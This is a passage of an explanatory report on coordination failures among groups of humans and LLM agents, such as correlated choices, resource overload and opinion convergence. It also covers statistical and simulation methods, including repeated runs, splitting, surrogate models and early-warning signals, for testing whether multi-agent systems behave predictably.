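In most sessions, three programs (bots) replaced three of the people without the others knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own if that was already the least common. With a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, it picked a colour at random instead. At 10%, each bot made a random pick about every 15 seconds. The bots took the best-connected, least-connected or random positions. The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, lists the results of all sessions. The table shows how many of 20 sessions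 each kind of group solved and the median time, with unsolved sessions counted as 300 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 12 solved, 171 s | 17 solved, 103 s | 10 solved, 298 s |
| Random | 9 solved, 300 s | 11 solved, 269 s | 10 solved, 297 s |
| Least connected | 10 solved, 267 s | 13 solved, 159 s | 14 solved, 71 s |

Groups without bots solved the problem in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. Only the well-connected bots with 10% noise made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Sessions with the least-connected bots and 30% noise had a lower median time, but six of them never finished. Every session used a new network, and some networks had thousands of solutions while others had only six. Adjusting for this variation lowered the p-value for the well-connected 10% bots to 0.005, which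 would narrowly remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons.

Well-connected bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. People near these bots also made fewer unusual choices and so got stuck more often. Bots with 30% noise shortened the unresolvable conflicts but created so many new ones that even people far from the bots became erratic. Bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the duration of the unresolvable ones, including between people who had no contact with a bot.

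These bots did about as well as three players whose colours the researchers had fixed in advance to fit a complete solution, although the bots knew only their neighbours' colours. People still preferred playing next to the bots without noise, so an operator who chose bots by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective ones.

### Noise that joins clusters and closes gaps

In bounded-confidence models, agents respond only to opinions close to their own. In the Hegselmann–Krause version, each agent moves to the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own. If ε is 0.2, clusters at 0.2 and 0.6 never influence each other, and the group stays divided.

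Su, Guo and colleagues (2017) proved in *Noise-induced synchronization of Hegselmann-Krause dynamics in full space* that random errors can end the division. The errors make each cluster's average opinion wander until two clusters come close enough to merge. If the errors always fall within a range no wider than ε, all opinions end up within ε of one another and stay there, whatever the starting point. If the range is wider, the opinions never stay within ε of one another permanently. With ε = 0.2, errors between −0.1 and 0.1 bring lasting agreement, while errors between −0.11 and 0.11 keep pushing some agents more than 0.2 apart.

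The threshold concerns permanent agreement. Errors drawn from a bell curve have no maximum size, so they fail the condition even if they are usually tiny, although separations may then be extremely rare. Weak noise also works slowly, since halving it makes a cluster take roughly four times as long to wander the same distance. The errors must also be independent, because if every agent received the same error, all clusters would shift together and the gap between them would remain. The opinion the group agrees on keeps wandering, so this kind of agreement is not evidence that the group is right.

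*Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (Giusti, 2023) reports a similar benefit for simulated robots. One hundred agents had to form a square grid with one-metre spacing, each using only the relative positions of others and a common compass direction. Without noise, they sometimes settled into patterns with holes. Small random disturbances moved them out of these patterns and improved the average result over 30 trials.

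| Kind of noise | Improves the grid | Increasingly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| In movement (standard deviation, model units) | up to 0.2 | from 0.45 |
| In measured distances | up to 10 cm | from 12.5 cm |

The measurement noise also included angle errors of about 4.5° at the lower limit. The largest helpful measurement noise is only slightly below the level at which performance deteriorates, so an engineer would have to know the sensors' own errors before adding more noise.

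### Spreading demand

Suppose 100 agents each request one unit of a resource with probability 1/2 in every round, and the capacity is 60 units. If they choose independently, demand averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 5, and it exceeds capacity in about 2% of rounds. If they all act on the same coin toss, demand is 100 units in half of the rounds and zero in the rest, so the resource is always either overloaded or idle.

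Raising capacity from 60 to 65 cuts overloads to about one round in a thousand when agents choose independently, but has no effect when they all follow the same coin toss.

Even a weak correlation between the agents' choices makes overload more likely. If demand still roughly follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.01 raises the overload rate from 2% to about 7%, and one of 0.05 raises it to about 20%.

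Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four LLM agents decide repeatedly whether to use a resource of fixed capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by independent coin tosses would overload it in 31.25%. The paper attributes the excess to similar reasoning that makes agents act together, but its data suggest that the agents' frequent requests were probably a larger cause. Four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would also overload the resource in about 72% of rounds. In groups of three with identical personalities, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated, yet some of these groups overloaded the resource in more than 80% of rounds. The comparison between large and small models is uncertain because personalities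 and other settings differed between the runs.

### Nine agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) distinguishes how often agents choose an option from whether they choose it together. In the final round of the test, nine agents each had one unfinished job. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Server A had recently failed, but every agent saw the same record showing that it was working again. The agents chose a server at the same time and could not communicate.

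A perfect division of the agents between A and B would complete eight jobs. If each agent independently chose A with the best probability, about 0.74, the group would complete 7.40 on average. If all nine chose A, the group would complete six and leave B idle.

None of the five models tested reached 7.40. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. The agents in the first four groups each used correct evidence sensibly, but each group still wasted a quarter of the available capacity.

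Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
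| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents sent 160 of 216 requests to server A when they shared a number and 158 when they did not. They used each server about as often in both conditions, so the gain of about two jobs came from their choices no longer being correlated. Haiku's agents did not use the numbers and showed no gain.

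Uniform choices do not always waste capacity. The loss disappeared for both models that Ezaki and colleagues tested, Luna and Haiku, when there were six jobs instead of nine or one more round to retry.

### Conformity in larger groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes similar failures among agents with more freedom to choose. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would therefore have chosen the same branch name at least 35% of the time, although they could have used almost any text. In another experiment, agents could communicate and were free to build anything impressive, yet more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler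 that can compile itself.

A third group shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

These are selected examples without a comparison group. The queue may also reflect incentives more than similarity, because varied agents would have the same reason to ask as often as possible. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models.

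Agents that start out different can also become alike by talking. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss a contested topic, such as immigration, for ten rounds. All agents in a group ran on the same small model. In a matching solo run, the same agents saw only their own earlier text. A separate model rated every position from −1 to 1.

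On average, the solo agents lost 44% of their initial variance in opinion, nearly all of it between the first two rounds. Groups in which everyone read everyone lost 86%, and groups with six or seven neighbours per agent lost 70% to 82%. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the solo agents. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, even though each side started with 12 agents. The agents saw arguments, not the popularity counts that caused herding in the song experiments.

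Three changes to the prompts preserved some variety but mostly delayed the loss by about one round. The most effective had agents answer twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and change their opinion only if both answers moved in the same direction. A panel of such agents may therefore provide far fewer independent checks than it has members.

### Why raising the temperature is not enough

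Fadel and colleagues' agents lost their variety even though each agent's choices were drawn separately at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature adds independent randomness to each agent's choice, but it doesn't remove the shared text that biases all the choices in the same direction.

In the example with 100 agents, suppose a shared status message pushes every agent strongly in the same direction, so that each requests the resource with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half. Given the message, the agents choose independently, and each still requests the resource half the time on average. But in half of the rounds, about 90 agents request it and overload it. If each choice is a single token, doubling the temperature moves the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 but barely changes the overload rate. Lowering the rate to about 26% takes a fivefold increase in temperature.

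More randomness can also make agents choose in the wrong proportions. In the test with two servers, an extremely high temperature would make agents choose A and B equally often, and the group would complete 6.37 jobs on average. This is little better than the six it completes when everyone chooses A, and well below the 7.40 possible with the right probability.

The benefit was also limited in experiments. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allowed. Higher temperatures made models better at making different choices but worse at making the same choice. People were better than models at differing at both extremes. Mori and Johnson found that flipping an agent's final decision with 15% probability kept choices more varied than a temperature of 0.7 did. Random wording does little to vary choices if a model still reaches the same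 conclusion.

Telling agents to choose at random does not solve the problem either. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) measured how far participation in groups of four agents was from a target of one third. Independent draws at that rate give an average squared error of 0.056. Even when the prompt told GPT-6.1 Sol to choose at random, the error was 0.120 higher when the four agents shared an identifier than when each had its own.

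### What the alternatives cost

Randomised waiting separates agents in time. An agent whose request fails waits for a random period before it tries again, a method that computer networks have long used. The formula for picking different targets applies here, with time slots in place of targets. Ten agents that choose among 100 slots all pick different slots 63% of the time, and with 1,000 slots they do so 96% of the time. However, the larger range raises the average wait from about 50 slots to 500. Many systems therefore start with a short range and double it after each collision.

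Waiting adds no capacity, and it gives an advantage to agents that ignore the rule. In the queue that Anthropic describes, an average wait of ten seconds would have cut each agent's requests by a factor of 300, but a single agent that kept asking 30 times per second would have taken most of the places, so the server has to enforce the wait. The random numbers should also come from ordinary software with a separate seed for each agent, because language models are biased when they pick random numbers and a shared seed would make all the agents wait equally long.

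A private random number can also assign agents to options directly. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use server B and all others to use A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. The designer has to know the capacities and the demand to set the cutoff, and an incomplete rule can reduce the number of completed jobs. When the rule told only agents with low numbers what to do, the other Luna agents also sent many requests to B, and completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25.

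Using different models replaces one shared bias with several, which helps only if the biases happen to balance. If Haiku and Gemini agents kept the habits they showed with the two servers, a group of six Haiku and three Gemini agents would complete about 7.7 jobs, while a group of three Haiku and six Gemini agents would complete about 6.8. Johnson (2026) found in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that mixing models increased overload when resources were scarce. The operator also has to run and test several models, some of which may be weaker.

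Explicit coordination is the only one of these methods that can reliably complete all eight jobs, and it can take as little as one message per agent. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a scheme in which agents broadcast random strings of bits and take turns in the order of the strings. With 20 bits each, 100 agents would have a tie only about 0.5% of the time. Such schemes need a working channel and agents that follow the agreed order. The duplicated ray tracers and compilers show that a shared channel alone may not be enough.

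Agents can sometimes coordinate without messages if each knows its role and can work out the same division of labour. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, agents prompted to do this completed 99.6% of tasks, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict one another. The method relies on agents reasoning alike, so mixing models could undermine it.

A central coordinator avoids this problem. *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents for each user often did worse than a single coordinator across four environments, although the size of the gap varied and the coordinator sometimes did worse. The paper cautions that shared workspaces may not have a coordinator. A coordinator also has to keep up with every request, and if it sends all the agents to the wrong server, their independent randomness can no longer limit the damage.

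## How to test whether a system of agents is predictable

An operator choosing between random waiting, a mix of models and a central coordinator needs to know how each would work in their system, and will not learn this by testing one agent at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together.

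One reason is that an agent's behaviour depends on what it has already seen. A test with a single prompt covers only one of the thousands of histories a group can produce. This is how groups in the naming game could settle on the word that their members chose less often when tested alone.

The error rate of single agents doesn't determine how often the group fails either. Suppose each of 20 agents errs independently 1% of the time. If a single error spoils the result, 18% of rounds fail. If the group fails only when five agents err together, as in the stag hunt, failures are extremely rare. Testing agents one at a time gives the same 1% in both cases and cannot show whether they would err at the same moment.

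Tests on small groups can also be misleading. In the naming game, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

### A test in five steps

A test needs a checkable outcome and a deadline. For example, "at least 95% of the agents use the same file format after 1,000 messages" is either true or false for every run, while "the agents coordinate well" is too vague to check. The choice of outcome matters because a group can be predictable in one respect and not in another. For example, its final vote may be the same in every run even though its wording always changes.

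The second step is to repeat the run from the same starting state with fresh random draws. This means resetting everything, including the agents' memories, shared files and the contents of any accounts they use. The share of runs with each outcome shows how predictable the system is under those exact conditions. Repeating a few runs with the recorded random draws is also useful. If the results still differ from the originals, some of the noise is outside the engineer's control. One very long run can't replace the repeated runs, because the agents may spend all of it in the state they happened to reach first.

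Next, the engineer varies details that should not matter, such as the agents' names, the order of the options or the wording of the task, and runs each version several times. Suppose 20 wordings with ten runs each give an overall success rate of 80%. Every wording might succeed 80% of the time, or 16 wordings might always succeed and four always fail. In the second case, anyone who knows the wording can predict the outcome. In committees of language models, results can vary widely between versions even when exact reruns are identical. The test still cannot cover every wording that users will write.

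In the fourth step, the engineer varies the number of agents and the strength of the noise, for example by testing 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents at several temperatures and rates of tool failure. This can reveal thresholds and help show whether agents copy one another or follow the majority. The results may not hold for groups larger than those tested. Agents in larger groups may also receive longer prompts, so the engineer should vary prompt length separately.

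Finally, the engineer compares whole distributions, because an average can hide that runs fall into groups with different outcomes. Two batches of runs of the same version also differ by chance. To allow for this, the engineer can pool the runs of both versions, divide them at random into two batches many times, and count how often the batches differ by at least as much as the two versions did. The song experiments used a similar random split to find the baseline for their unpredictability measure, U.

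Comparing how often two versions of a system produce an outcome takes more runs than most tests include. If the outcome occurs in about half the runs, the estimate of its frequency has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and about five with 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60%, an engineer needs about 390 runs of each version.

### 739 questions, ten times each

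In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) carried out the second step on a deployed assistant that answers questions about software products. The assistant decides what to search for, how many searches to make and when to stop. The researchers asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the same settings, and checked whether it found the documentation page known to contain the answer.

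It found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It did so in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions and in at least one run for 69.4%. It never found the page for 30.6%, so only 18.5% of the questions, about 137, had mixed results. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance in each run, it would have found the page all ten times for fewer than 1% of them. The 61.5% average therefore combines a large majority of questions with predictable results and a smaller group for which one run is a poor guide to the next.

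Gupta and colleagues also compared the runs in pairs. Ten runs per question give 45 pairs, or 33,255 across all questions. A language model judged that the two answers differed in substance in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter. For each of these pairs, the researchers found the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
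| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, found in 20.1% of the pairs, was the number of searches the assistant made at once in its first round. But even runs with matching searches contradicted each other on facts in 185 pairs. For example, users cannot reset a certain kind of workspace according to one answer, but can, with caution, according to another.

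The percentages depend on the similarity thresholds used to decide when two searches or two pieces of reasoning count as different, and the researchers did not try other thresholds. The first difference between two runs may not be the one that changed the answer. To find out, an engineer would have to replay one run with the other's number of searches and check whether its answer changes to match the other's. Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing such planning decisions but have not tested the effect.

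The study covers a single agent, so its figures do not describe groups. The same method can be applied to groups by finding the first message between agents that differs across runs, instead of the first search that differs.

### How many clean runs are enough

Ten runs per question are too few to measure rare events, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

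p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A system that fails in one of every eight runs still has about a 7% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and each scenario either always fails or never does. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. The assistant was close to this extreme, since the search result was the same all ten times for 81.5% of the questions. Likewise, a run with 50 agents counts as one observation, not 50, if the outcome concerns the whole group.

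Reid and colleagues recommend provoking rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear in repeated normal runs. A tester might cut a communication channel, give two agents contradictory goals or insert a malfunctioning agent. This is a good way to discover that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure would occur, because the tester chose the conditions.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

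Splitting is a simulation method that estimates the frequency of a rare event without changing the probabilities of the agents' actions. It divides the route to the event into stages that are each fairly likely.

Suppose 90% of a group uses format A, and the failure is a drop to 50% before a deadline. An engineer starts 1,000 copies of the system and saves the complete state of each copy at the moment its share of A first falls to 80%. If 100 copies get that far, the first stage has a probability of about 10%. The engineer then starts 1,000 new copies from the saved states, with new random draws and whatever time was left, and counts how many fall to 70%. Two more stages lead to 60% and 50%. If each stage has a probability of 10%, the failure has a probability of

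0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

This takes 4,000 partial runs and, in the ideal case, has a typical error of about 19% of the estimate. Ordinary repetition would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy, and 4,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failures.

The method fails under several conditions that are common with LLM agents:

- The engineer has to save and copy everything that affects the future, including memories, files and pending messages. A live website or an outside service has no saved state to return to.
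- Copies that start from the same state must be able to separate. With deterministic software at temperature 0, all of them would repeat the same run.
- The measure of progress has to match the route to failure. If a takeover really depends on which few well-connected agents switch, the share of A ranks the states badly, and most copies start from states that lead nowhere.
- Some failures have no intermediate stages. A faulty tool that makes every agent switch at once takes the group from 90% to 0% in a single step, so splitting makes it no easier to find.

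A few survivors of an early stage can become the ancestors of nearly all later copies. The estimates then vary more than the simple calculation suggests, so the engineer should repeat the whole procedure several times to measure this variation.

### Cheap stand-ins for language models

Thousands of runs with language models are expensive, but a surrogate model can simulate the group on a laptop by replacing each agent with a simple formula fitted to its answers. The studies of the naming game and of majority-following used this approach, and Itkin made it a general procedure. The researcher chooses a group outcome to study, asks the model a few hundred to a few thousand questions using the simulation's own prompts, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to the answers, and runs it at many group sizes. The formula is not fitted to the group outcome, so that outcome can be used to test it.

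One target was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reported realistic links between unemployment and inflation and between unemployment and output. Before fitting anything, Itkin checked whether agents that ignored their surroundings and worked with a probability of one half would produce the same links. They reproduced the link with output, with a correlation of −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people at work. Matching that link would therefore have been no evidence that the surrogate was right. The same check is useful in any test of a group, because we can't learn anything about the agents from an outcome that random agents also produce.

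Whether a surrogate works depends largely on what each agent sees. If all agents react to the same public number, the average agent is a good summary, and the error shrinks as 1/√N. If agents see different things, three problems can arise.

If agents share information only within communities, each community's misperceptions push its members in the same direction. The error then stops falling as the group grows, unless the number of communities grows too. A surrogate that models each community separately can correct this.

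The agents' response to what they perceive may also be curved. For example, each agent might act with a probability equal to the square of the demand it perceives. If half perceive 0.4 and half 0.8, they act 40% of the time on average, but a surrogate agent that perceives the average, 0.6, acts 36% of the time. Adding agents does not remove this gap. In Itkin's tests with DeepSeek's model, the error for spending decisions kept falling as the group grew, but the error for decisions to work stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200.

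When agents interact only with their neighbours, predictions depend on the network. Itkin's surrogate of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents, predicted that news of a party would reach 11.4 agents, compared with 13 in the original simulation. But the prediction ranged from about 7 to 19 depending on the assumed number of acquaintances, so the close match is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate.

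A surrogate can also fail because the agents have long memories or because it leaves out part of the environment. Itkin's simulated traders followed trends and one another, as the language models did, but produced none of the large price jumps seen in real markets until he increased the effect of trades on prices. The interviews with the models contained no information about that setting.

Small errors also accumulate. If the surrogate is wrong by at most ε per step and its dynamics multiply existing errors by at most L, the error after T steps is at most

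ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.8, the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.05. With L = 1.2, the upper limit on the error after 20 steps is about 1.9, which is uninformative because the error in a share between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1 anyway. A surrogate is therefore least reliable near a boundary between basins, where a forecast would be most valuable.

Surrogates are poorly suited to estimating rare mistakes by single agents. If a model makes a certain error once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 3,000 decisions has only a 26% chance of containing an example. A formula fitted to that sample would probably leave the error out, in which case the error would not appear even in a billion simulated runs.

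### Warning signs before a tipping point

Operators also need to monitor running systems that they cannot restart. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews a method that ecologists and climate scientists use for this. It applies when conditions slowly change until the system's present attractor disappears, which is one meaning of "tipping point". As that point approaches, the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

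Let yₙ be the group's distance from its attractor at the nth reading. Between readings, the group recovers part of the way and receives a new random kick:

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σεₙ, where a = e^(λΔt).

Here λ is the slope of the drift at the attractor, a negative number, Δt is the time between readings, and εₙ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between successive readings, called the autocorrelation, is a. If the variance V is the same at every reading, then V = a²V + σ², so

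V = σ²/(1 − a²).

As the system nears the tipping point, λ approaches zero, so a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. The group's state increasingly resembles its recent past and wanders further. The variance is 1.3σ² at a = 0.5 and 10.3σ² at a = 0.95.

The response curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models gives an example. Take 1,000 agents with β = 2 that hold an opinion they disfavour, and suppose messages from outside gradually strengthen their leaning, h, against it. The disfavoured opinion loses its attractor at h ≈ 0.27. If each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the curve implies these values on the way there:

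| Leaning h | Recovery rate | Correlation of readings one time unit apart | Typical fluctuation of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.021 |
| 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.047 |

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, argue that a warning of a tipping point is valid only if the variance and the autocorrelation both rise, because stronger noise alone would raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged. In their simulation of a double well that slowly loses one of its wells, both rose before the jump, but the rise in autocorrelation was much harder to distinguish from chance.

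*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied the idea to a simulated community of LLM agents, comparing versions with and without particular values. The autocorrelation was 0.985 in one version and 0.958 in another, and the paper interprets the lower value as a greater distance from a tipping point. By the formula above, a disturbance would take about 46 readings to halve in the first version and 16 in the second. The comparison ranks the two communities but cannot show how far either is from collapse. A slow trend in the data would also raise the autocorrelation.

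Scheffer and colleagues point out a more direct method, which is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. This is impractical for most natural systems but much easier with software. An operator could copy a running group, change the choices of 5% of the agents in the copy, and repeat the test weekly to see whether recovery is slowing.

### Switches that come without warning

A group can also leave an attractor that is not weakening. In a second simulation, Ditlevsen and Johnsen kept the double well fixed, used stronger noise, and waited until chance alone carried the system into the other well. The variance and autocorrelation did not rise in the 900 time units before the switch. By Kramers' formula, the mean wait at this noise level is about 13,000 time units, so the chance of a switch in any period of 900 is about 7%. Someone who knew the landscape and the noise could have calculated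 that risk in advance, but could not have predicted by measuring the fluctuations that the switch would happen in this particular period.

The same researchers used a Greenland ice core to look for warning signs before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They found no significant increase in either signal and concluded that noise had probably caused the warmings.

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three ways a system can tip. Its attractor can lose stability, noise can push the system away from the attractor, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. The third needs neither noise nor a loss of stability. In their simplest model, the attractor moves at speed r and the system closes the gap at rate k, so the system trails the attractor by r/k. The system tips if this lag exceeds the distance from the attractor to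 the edge of the region where the system can still recover. A group of agents might adapt to new instructions introduced over a month but fall into disorder if it received them all within an hour. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect the usual warning signs to work for tipping caused by noise or by most rapid changes.

Logs can also contain false warning signs of collapse. According to *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), a system that switches by chance has usually just made an unusually long excursion from its attractor, which raises the variance and autocorrelation at the end of the data. An engineer who examines only the runs that collapsed will therefore find warning signs in some of them even though the system was not losing stability. The engineer can count the false alarms by applying the same analysis to runs that did not collapse.

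The signals can even move in the opposite direction. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, showed that variance and autocorrelation fall before a switch if a basin becomes narrower and its sides steeper. Slowing down may also give no useful warning even where it occurs in principle, according to the title of a 2026 study of honey bee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

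Small fluctuations are weak evidence that a group of agents is safe. Growing fluctuations justify a closer look, but estimating the risk of a chance switch requires repeated runs, splitting or a surrogate model.

### From tests to deployment

A report by Hammond and colleagues lists unstable dynamics among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. Its main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that fast trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Testing one algorithm alone could not have revealed the feedback between the algorithms. The report also covers cycles, chaos and abrupt changes in a group's behaviour, but notes that most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic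 dynamics in frontier AI systems.

The proposed safeguards include automatic pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, limits on the number of interacting agents, and control over whether agents update at the same time. A pause has an advantage over an early warning because it responds to the switch in behaviour itself, whatever the cause, but it helps only if it takes effect faster than the damage spreads.

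Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations that control all of their own agents test them in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the organisation should find out why before going further. People usually supervise pilots closely, which can hide coordination failures that appear once the supervision is relaxed.

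The report suggests a safety factor to account for the gap between simulation and reality. If a simulation fails at rate p, the organisation plans for a rate of n × p, with a larger n for less trustworthy simulations. This doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate would be safer. After 20 clean runs that bound is 14%, and a factor of three raises it to 42%, so 20 clean runs establish little about how often the real system will fail.

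Tests also need to be repeated when the system changes. Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent, since small changes can alter how a group behaves. By that standard, 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1% only for the version tested, so an operator who updates the model every month needs a test that is practical to repeat monthly.
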